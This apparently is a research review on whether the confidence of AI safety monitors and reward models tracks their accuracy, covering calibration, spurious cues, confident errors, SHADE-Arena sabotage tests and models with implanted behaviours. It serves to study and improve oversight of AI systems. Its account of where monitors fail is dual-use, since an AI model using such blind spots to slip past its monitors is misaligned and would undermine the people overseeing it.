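Liu and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for their monitors on two data sets, WildGuardMix and HarmBench, but didn't tabulate the accuracy or the number of verdicts in each bin. Readers therefore can't test whether a dip in a diagram is more than chance.

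Many bins probably contain too few verdicts to give a reliable accuracy. The diagrams divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 equal bins, and a monitor with two verdicts never has a confidence below 0.5, so at most eight bins contain any verdicts. If 80% of verdicts are in the top bin, HarmBench's 239 prompts leave about seven verdicts for each of the other seven bins, and one error changes a bin's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. WildGuardMix's 1,725 prompts leave about 49 per bin, and a ten-point dip between two of those bins is only about one standard error.

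### Two figures that imply a fall

Two of the audit's figures imply that accuracy fell with confidence in at least one case, the first Llama Guard on the HarmBench prompts. It missed 49.8% of the harmful prompts and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 68.1%.

Count a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin can't be larger than the average distance between its verdicts' confidences and these results. Therefore

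0.681 ≤ 0.498 × (average confidence when wrong) + 0.502 × (1 − average confidence when right)

Even if the monitor was 100% confident whenever it was wrong, its average confidence when right was at most 64%. Confidence is never below 50%, so its average confidence when wrong was at least 86%. Accuracy must therefore fall as confidence rises over at least part of the range. This assumes the two figures describe the same verdicts, which the paper doesn't confirm.

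However, all 239 prompts in this test are harmful, so every "unsafe" verdict is right and every "safe" verdict is wrong. The fall in accuracy shows only that Llama Guard was more confident in its "safe" verdicts than in its "unsafe" ones. On a set of harmless prompts, the same tendency would make accuracy rise with confidence. The event probability curve would be flat at 100% whatever scores the monitor gave, so the test can't show whether it scores harmful prompts below harmless ones.

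### Badly calibrated models with a useful order

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as monitors on seven benchmarks of about 200 items each. Half the items in each benchmark were harmful. For each item, the model chose either (A) to flag the content or (B) not to flag it. Its confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose.

All six models were overconfident. Hu reports each model's error rate on all its verdicts, on the most confident 80% and on the most confident 50%. The accuracy in each slice follows from these figures:

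| Model | Least confident 20% | Next 30% | Most confident 50% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61% | 88% | 96% | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64% | 80% | 92% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 77% | 92% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 64% | 88% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 55% | 64% | 75% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 40% | 67% | 0.368 |

For every model, the most confident half of the verdicts was more accurate than either of the two less confident slices. Accuracy fell as confidence rose only between Llama's two less confident slices, from 41% to 40%. Those slices contain about 280 and 420 verdicts, so the standard error of the difference is nearly four percentage points, and the drop could easily be due to chance. Accuracy could still fall within the most confident half, because slices this wide wouldn't reveal it.

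Dropping the least confident half of the verdicts lowered the error rate more than dropping a random half, for every model. The advantage ranged from 7.4 percentage points for OLMo to 13.5 for Mistral. Llama had by far the worst ECE but an advantage of 13.2 points, while OLMo had almost the best ECE and the smallest advantage. A severely miscalibrated model can therefore still rank its verdicts usefully by confidence, but that doesn't make it a good monitor. Llama was still wrong on a third of the verdicts in its most confident half.

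Hu then recalibrated each model with a single temperature, which cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and left the order unchanged. Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the letter probabilities but worse at ranking their errors.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (October 2026) also found that calibration and ranking can differ. It tested two models, Jev and Laya. Jev's high-confidence verdicts were consistently more accurate than its verdicts overall. Laya's confidence was sometimes competitive on the Brier score but still weak at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

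### Nearly calibrated on harmful items only

Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. This gap is more simply explained by Llama's tendency to flag most items than by a better understanding of harmful content. It flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of benign ones, usually with high confidence. A monitor that flagged everything with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0 on harmful items and 1 on benign ones, even if it had learned nothing about harm.

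OLMo showed the opposite pattern. It missed 54% of harmful items but raised false alarms on only 10% of benign ones. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones.

These figures help to diagnose a monitor, but an operator can't use them to decide which verdicts to trust, because the operator knows the verdict but not whether the item is harmful. With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, Llama's error rates mean that its flags were right 52% of the time and its decisions not to flag 66% of the time. For OLMo, the figures were 82% and 63%.

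### Spurious features beneath a rising curve

Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "don't flag" and retested four of the models on three benchmarks. This shouldn't affect the verdicts, but in four of the twelve cases it reversed the model's main type of error. On a benchmark of moral judgements, Gemma had missed 6% of immoral actions and flagged 26% of acceptable ones. After the swap, it missed 46% and flagged 4%. OLMo changed even more. Its misses fell from 80% to 2%, and its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%.

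Gemma's and OLMo's verdicts thus depended partly on the position of an answer, which has nothing to do with harm. But with the letters in their original order, both models' accuracy rose with confidence across all three slices. A developer who looked only at those slices would have no reason to suspect the fault.

Some dedicated monitors judge a response partly by the prompt before it. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. The monitors should have given each response the same verdict both times, but Qwen3Guard flagged responses 42 percentage points more often after an unsafe prompt, and WildGuard 31 points more often. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the response with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

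A monitor that takes the shortcut of judging a response by its prompt will usually be right on a test set where most harmful prompts get harmful responses, so its accuracy may not fall as its confidence rises. Testing it on both a safe and an unsafe response to each prompt would reveal the shortcut.

In another experiment, a misleading cue raised both errors and confidence. Lek and colleagues tested monitors on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, or trigger words, with about 113 prompts for each number of trigger words. As that number rose from one to two to three, Granite Guardian's false alarms rose from two to six to twelve, and its average confidence in them rose from 61% to 65% to 71%. These counts are small, and a confidence of 71% is too low for the errors to affect the high-confidence end of most monitors' curves.

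### Where the order fails on one source of content

A monitor's confidence may rank its verdicts well within each source of content but badly when sources are mixed. Hu selected the most confident half of each model's verdicts in two ways, first from all benchmarks pooled together and then from each benchmark separately. OLMo's error rate on the selected verdicts was 24.7% with pooling and averaged 19.3% with separate selection. Llama's rates were 33.2% and 29.9%. The two methods gave similar rates for the other four models.

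Confident errors on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses to risky questions, could account for much of OLMo's poor pooled result. OLMo flagged 6% of the harmful items and 7% of the benign ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Its ECE was 0.446, and since it was right about half the time, its average confidence was probably around 94%. It made about 100 errors on BeaverTails, and the most confident half of all its verdicts contained only about 173 errors. On another benchmark, Aegis, its ECE was only 0.039.

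The appendix reports error rates and ECE for each benchmark but not selective accuracy. Accuracy may therefore have fallen as confidence rose on a single benchmark without affecting the averages much.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a model on 306 examples from three adversarial data sets of safety tasks and found that right answers were no more likely than wrong ones to have higher confidence (AUROC about 0.50). The result was the same for 19 measures of confidence and 20 recalibrated versions. With about 71 errors among the 306 answers, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04.

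The main cause was SHADE-Arena, a test involving sabotage by AI agents. The model was right on only 59.4% of its 106 examples, but its confidence remained high. The overall accuracy of 76.8% implies that it was right on about 86% of the examples in the other two data sets. Even if accuracy rises with confidence within each data set, combining a hard one, on which the model was confidently wrong, with two easier ones can hide this. An AUROC of 0.50 is also compatible with accuracy that rises with confidence and then falls, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell at high confidence.

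### Scores stuck at zero and one

The reasoning monitor that Na examined is saturated, with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. Its accuracy curve is almost a single point at full confidence, so we could not see whether accuracy falls or rises steadily with confidence.

The monitor's confidence probably saturates because it writes its reasoning before its verdict. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, so the probability of the final word reflects how clearly the reasoning favored that verdict rather than how likely the verdict is to be right.

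Saturation also makes false alarms harder to limit. Operators normally raise the threshold to reduce them, but this doesn't help if harmful and harmless texts share the same top score. When Na allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the reasoning monitor kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

Running the reasoning several times and using the share of runs that agree as the confidence would still give most texts full confidence. In Na's experiment, repeating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Na's own monitor, which writes no reasoning, had scores spread over the whole range and an ECE of 4.3%. Dropping the least confident half of its verdicts reduced its error rate from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images.

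Many commercial monitors give no score. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, estimated confidence from outside by training other models to predict whether a monitor's verdict is right. They tested this on three monitors, each time on a data set left out of training. The best predictions roughly halved the error rate averaged over all levels of selection, from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22, but performance varied sharply between data sets. An accuracy curve based on such predictions depends on both the outside model and the monitor, so either could cause a fall.

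### What a count of confident errors leaves out

Lek and colleagues measured the share of all texts that a monitor gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. Their own monitor, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of a text and checks which label, "safe" or "unsafe", better helps it reconstruct them. It had a low ECE and a low share of confident errors, while Qwen3Guard's share was substantially higher. The paper plots these shares but doesn't list the numbers.

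Confident errors are the most dangerous kind for an operator who acts only on confident verdicts, but the share of texts a monitor gets confidently wrong doesn't show whether its accuracy falls as confidence rises. Suppose two monitors each get 5% of all texts wrong with confidence above 90%. If the first is that confident in 95% of its verdicts, it is right on 94.7% of them. If the second is that confident in only 20% of its verdicts, it is right on 75% of them. The second monitor's accuracy may well fall at the highest confidence levels, while the first's may keep rising. Researchers would also need the number of confident correct verdicts and the accuracy in the lower-confidence bins to distinguish the two cases.

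### A classifier whose inputs change

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied simple classifiers that read a language model's embedding of a text, which is a list of numbers representing the text. If developers update the language model without retraining the classifier, the classifier may receive embeddings that differ from those it was trained on. The team simulated this by altering the embeddings of online comments from CivilComments, a data set on which Jones and colleagues had found mixed results for the worst group.

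Accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to guessing on a balanced test set, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

The paper gives conflicting evidence on whether accuracy fell as confidence rose or dropped at every confidence level. Its main text reports 56% accuracy at 90% confidence, slightly above the overall figure, which suggests that accuracy dropped across the board and barely varied with confidence. But a figure caption reports only 36% accuracy for high-confidence predictions at the largest disturbance, which would mean that accuracy did fall as confidence rose. The text and caption also give different ECEs for the largest disturbance, 22.6% and 26.9%, so they may describe different runs.

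As with reward models, normally distributed noise that is independent and equally large for every text can flatten a rising event probability curve but can't make it fall. If the 36% figure is right, something more systematic probably happened, or the curve combined verdicts of different quality.

The experiment may also not represent small updates. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about one degree. But their formula adds this noise to each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. That would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they shifted all embeddings in the same direction, which is hard to explain because such a shift should change every score by nearly the same amount and barely change their order.

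### Separate curves for each verdict and source

Monitors should have separate accuracy curves for flagged and unflagged items, since pooling the two can make accuracy fall with confidence even when it rises for each verdict. An experiment by Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, supports this advice. They trained small models to estimate, from a monitor's internal state, whether its verdict was wrong, using either one model for all verdicts or separate models for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. Verdicts corrected with the separate models agreed better with the intended policy in all 60 paired comparisons, across three monitors and two data sets.

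Each source of content should have its own curves too, because OLMo's confidence clearly meant something different on BeaverTails than on Aegis. This takes many labels. Seven sources and two verdicts make 14 curves. With five bins per curve and 140 verdicts per bin, enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 95% to 85%, a developer would need 9,800 labelled verdicts. Rare verdicts make this harder. OLMo flagged only about 13 of its 200 BeaverTails items, too few for any curve. A developer with fewer labels could start by comparing the accuracy of each source's most confident flags with that of its next most confident flags, and do the same for passes.

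None of these studies reports such curves with the number of verdicts in each bin. None compares otherwise similar monitors with and without a known fault either, so they can't show how often a fault makes accuracy fall as confidence rises. The pooled curves from balanced benchmarks may look different on real traffic, where harmful content is usually much rarer. Some of the missing curves could be plotted without new experiments, because Hu has released the individual verdicts and confidence scores for all six general-purpose models and four dedicated monitors.

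## How good a test is the curve, and what should follow a fall?

Doctors judge a screening test by its detection rate, the share of ill people it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of healthy people it flags. The same two rates would measure how well a fall in the accuracy curve distinguishes faulty models from sound ones.

In an invented example, 30 of 100 reward models rely on a spurious feature. The curve falls in 30% of those 30 models and in 20% of the other 70, so it falls in 9 faulty models and 14 sound ones. Since 9 of the 23 models with a fall are faulty, a fall raises the probability of the fault from 30% to 39%. Of the 77 models whose curves rise throughout, 21 are faulty, so a rising curve lowers the probability only to 27%.

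Better rates would make the test more useful:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Probability of the fault after a fall | Probability of the fault after a rising curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 39% | 27% |
| 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |

Reducing false alarms makes a falling curve much stronger evidence of a fault, but hardly strengthens the evidence from a rising curve that there is no fault. Only detecting a larger share of faults does that.

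The answer also depends on how common the fault is. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found a significant length-related bias in every one. If 95 of 100 models rely on some spurious feature, then at the original rates, a fall in accuracy raises the probability that a model is one of them only from 95% to 97%. Developers therefore need to ask whether a model relies on a particular feature, or whether it relies on any spurious feature strongly enough to do harm.

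### The two rates are still unknown

No published study appears to have measured these rates for accuracy curves. The closest studies plant known faults in models and test other ways of finding them.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, studied software that searches for blindspots, groups of similar images on which a classifier does badly. They planted one to three blindspots in each of 100 classifiers by mislabelling the training images that belonged to them. Four search methods found between 43% and 88% of the blindspots. On real photographs, the methods found only 9% to 48%, even under a more lenient criterion.

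These are detection rates, but the study has no matching false alarm rate. It reports that 2% to 9% of the suspected blindspots were wrong, but every model had at least one real blindspot, so the results don't show how often the software would raise an alarm about a model with none.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared sound and faulty models. To make the faulty ones, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They tested explanation methods, such as maps of the pixels that most influenced a verdict. The methods couldn't reliably reveal the fault to users who didn't know what to look for, and the pixel maps sometimes pointed to a planted signal in sound models too. But the study measured false alarms by the similarity between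 two explanations, not by the share of sound models wrongly flagged. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached the more hopeful result that explanations do contain information about unknown signals.

Another recent test, *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), looks at confidence in single answers. Language models tended to be confident early when they took shortcuts in their reasoning, while their confidence grew gradually when they reasoned faithfully. No measure of confidence detected the shortcuts well in every setting.

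### How to measure them

A team could train 600 small reward models on the same comparisons. For half, it would add a phrase such as "Hope this helps!" mainly to the preferred responses. For the other half, it would add the phrase equally often to preferred and rejected responses, so that the phrase doesn't indicate which response is preferred. *AuditBench* (2026), which provides 56 language models with implanted behaviours for testing auditing tools, shows that planting faults in many language models is practical.

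Before drawing any curves, the team should add the phrase to new responses and measure how much each model's score changes, because planting can fail. In Plumb and colleagues' main experiment with photographs, 25 of 90 models didn't learn all the intended blindspots.

The team would then apply one test for a fall, fixed in advance, to every model. To have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 30% from a false alarm rate of 20%, it needs about

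(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.1² ≈ 290

models of each kind.

The cue phrase should vary in strength, as in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), which trained image classifiers on data with three degrees of correlation between a shortcut and the label. Each model also needs two curves, one on data where the phrase still goes with the better response and one on data where it doesn't, because the first curve may not reveal the cue while it still works. Some of the test data should contain wrong labels and mixed sources, or the false alarm rate will look too low. Overfitting and exploitable regions would each need a separate group of models, since the curve may detect one fault better than another.

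How the team plants the fault could affect the result. Mislabelling a whole group of training images, as Plumb and colleagues did, teaches a model to be confidently wrong about that group. Natural spurious features often have weaker effects, so mislabelling would probably make the curve look like a better test than it is. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted blindspots differ from natural ones.

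### Six steps after a fall

Without known rates, a fall is a reason to investigate. It makes sense to check the harmless explanations first:

1. Test the fall on fresh data from the same source, with bins and a statistical test chosen in advance. If the fall doesn't return, chance is the likely explanation.
2. Ask annotators to relabel a random sample of confident errors mixed with confident correct judgements, without seeing the model's verdict or the old label. If the corrected curve rises, wrong labels caused the fall.
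3. Draw a separate curve for each source and, for a monitor, each verdict. If all of these curves rise, the fall came from mixing them.
4. Look for a feature that the remaining confident errors share. If there is none, overfitting becomes more plausible, and the developer can compare curves from versions saved earlier in training.
5. Change the suspected feature while keeping the content the same. If the scores barely move, the feature merely accompanies the errors.
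6. Retrain or correct the model so that it no longer relies on the feature, then redraw the curve on the same data. If the fall remains, the feature wasn't the whole cause.

Retraining can change a curve by chance, so step 6 needs a control model, retrained in the same way but without the correction.

For classifiers with more than two possible answers, another easy check before step 4 is to recompute confidence in a different way from the same outputs. This removed the fall that Cattelan and Silva found in an image classifier, and their best method needed fewer than 500 labelled images to tune.

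The order of the steps also fits a result by Rabanser and Papernot. They show that the gap between a model's selective accuracy and the ideal is at most a sum of terms including sampling error, label noise, the model's distance from the best possible predictor, and poor ranking. The first two steps deal with sampling error and label noise, which are not flaws in the model.

In the invented example, suppose the first three steps clear 11 of the 14 sound models whose curves fall, and mistakenly clear one of the 9 faulty ones. That leaves 11 models, 8 of them faulty, so the probability of the fault rises from 39% to 73%. But the procedure has missed 22 of the 30 faulty models, 21 of them because their curves never fell. Developers should therefore test for likely spurious features even when the curve rises.

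### Finding what the errors share

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) automated the search for a shared feature. They trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. They then trained a second, much simpler classifier to predict the first one's mistakes from a list of numbers representing each image. The second classifier could only draw a flat boundary between right and wrong verdicts, so it had to find a single direction along which the errors differed from the correct verdicts.

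Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that this method flagged as likely errors. Selecting images on which the original classifier had low confidence identified these groups less reliably, and an accuracy curve doesn't show which cases go wrong. The method can also describe a direction in words by finding the caption that best matches it.

Jain and colleagues took these numbers mainly from CLIP, a separate model of images and text, rather than from the faulty model's own internal representation. A network that has memorised the few old women in its training data may represent them quite differently from old women in new photographs, which would hide what the errors have in common.

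The method learns from errors, so it will miss a cue that still gives the right answer on all the validation data. In the test on faces, the team used validation data balanced by age and gender, which guaranteed plenty of errors. Rare groups are harder to find. Three of the four methods that Plumb and colleagues tested were worse at finding blindspots that were more narrowly defined, and many of the failures came from merging several blindspots into one.

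*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns in text and write each as a small program that returns true or false. The programs can check a whole training set for these patterns, and statistical tests then select the ones that go with a particular label. In online comments labelled for toxicity, the method found ten such patterns, six of which involved words for demographic groups.

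A pattern in the data isn't necessarily a fault in the model. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, one pattern raised the odds of the label "contradiction" about tenfold, but neither of the two models tested relied on it. A pattern can also be a legitimate guide to the right answer. In the safety part of a reward model benchmark, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which is often the right response to a harmful request.

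This method can miss patterns that are hard to write as a short program, such as a misleading tone or topic. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates written explanations of a reward model's preferences. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six suspected biases.

### Changing one feature at a time

Controlled edits show whether a model relies on a suspected feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon. They compared the preferences of reward models and language-model judges with the majority of three human votes on each pair of responses. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed more than half the time.

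The ordinary accuracy curve could easily miss this. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two responses had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that favoured lists would therefore be right more often than wrong on held-out comparisons from the same source. The edits separate the list from the content that usually comes with it.

But the 39.4% overstates the models' faults, because three votes are a noisy standard. Suppose 40% of people prefer the edited response in every pair. A model that always picks the original would agree with most people, but it would disagree with the majority of three random voters 35% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues call such disagreement "miscalibration", but it doesn't involve the models' confidence.

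Edits also tend to change more than they should. A language model asked to make a response more flattering may also correct its typos, and the reward model may be responding to the better spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by having the language model add the feature and then remove it, and comparing the two rewritten versions.

For example, a response with typos might score 2.0. A rewrite that adds flattery also corrects the typos and scores 3.5. A second rewrite removes the flattery and scores 3.2. Flattery seems to add 1.5 points if we compare the first rewrite with the original, but only 0.3 if we compare the two rewrites, which both have correct spelling.

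Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to create their pairs. This method gives the right average effect if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the feature. It can fail if adding flattery always makes a response longer and removing flattery always makes the response shorter, because the two versions would then still differ in length.

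A test that edits many responses should also include features that ought to have no effect. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" go with positive labels because they express a positive opinion. They replaced such words but kept the opinion the same, and none of the 13 patterns they tested affected the models' predictions. That is reassuring, but if the 13 tests were independent, a false alarm rate of up to about 20% could still produce this result. In a separate check of 100 edits from their main experiments, 94 kept the right label.

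Controlled edits only test features that someone has thought of. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches more widely, by finding the words that most affect a reward model's scores and rewording the responses at those points until the preference flips. It starts with pairs that the model gets right, so these faults don't appear as errors in the original test. But its successes don't show how often ordinary wording causes errors, because the search looks for the worst case.

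### Removing the feature

If a model relies on a feature, the developer can retrain it on edited examples. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs that marked the response with the exaggerated feature as worse. This reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, with about the same accuracy on a general benchmark. Most of the disagreement remained, so if accuracy still falls with confidence after such retraining, the feature may still be the cause. The developer should repeat the edits to check whether the model still relies on the feature.

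Fein and colleagues removed features without retraining. To find the direction that represents length, they averaged a reward model's internal activity over long correct answers and subtracted the average over short correct answers. If p is this direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activity for a new response, the corrected activity is

h − (p·h)p

This removes only the part of h that lies along p. The reward model then calculates its score from the corrected activity. In an older reward model that favoured long responses, the rank correlation between length and score dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across all five models on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

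The correction allows a cleaner version of step 6, because it leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It works only if the model represents the feature roughly as a single direction. It reduced biases related to length, expressions of doubt and the position of an answer, but it failed for a simple kind of flattery, agreeing with the user. The team couldn't reduce the models' agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing their agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

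A third option is to recalibrate each group separately. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) argue that a shortcut makes a medical classifier overconfident in one group of patients and underconfident in the other. Among patients for whom the shortcut was misleading, their classifier usually ranked healthy people as more likely to be ill than people who were ill (AUROC 0.23, where 0.5 is chance). Recalibrating the groups separately raised the AUROC to 0.73. Ordinary temperature scaling couldn't do this because it doesn't change the ranking.

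Correcting by group requires a label showing which group each example belongs to. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared several correction methods, and all but one needed these labels. Ravuru and Srivastava's programs can supply the labels automatically. When the two researchers used their patterns to balance the groups and retrained only the last layer of a toxicity classifier, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59% to 72%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

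### Comparing several reward models

A developer can also score the same responses with several reward models and look for disagreement. This needs no human labels, even for the outputs of an optimised policy. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy curve was nearly ideal, but disagreement between reward models revealed over-optimisation.

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each of ten models scores a response as its true quality plus a shared error and an individual error, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the ten scores shrinks the individual error to about 0.32 but leaves the shared error at 1, so the average has a typical error of about 1.05. The spread between the models reflects only their individual errors, so it makes the average look more than three times as precise as it is.

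Comparing the scores of Fein and colleagues' five reward models could expose one bias but would miss another. The oldest model favoured long answers while several newer ones penalised them, so their disagreement could reveal the problem. But all five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", so a developer who relied on disagreement would not notice that bias. Fein and colleagues also point out that an ensemble can't isolate and remove a particular spurious feature.

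Models with different architectures and training data are less likely to share errors than copies trained on the same comparisons in a different order, but they may still share the mistakes of human annotators. A controlled edit, such as one that compares a hesitant correct answer with a polished wrong one, can catch these mistakes if someone checks the facts.
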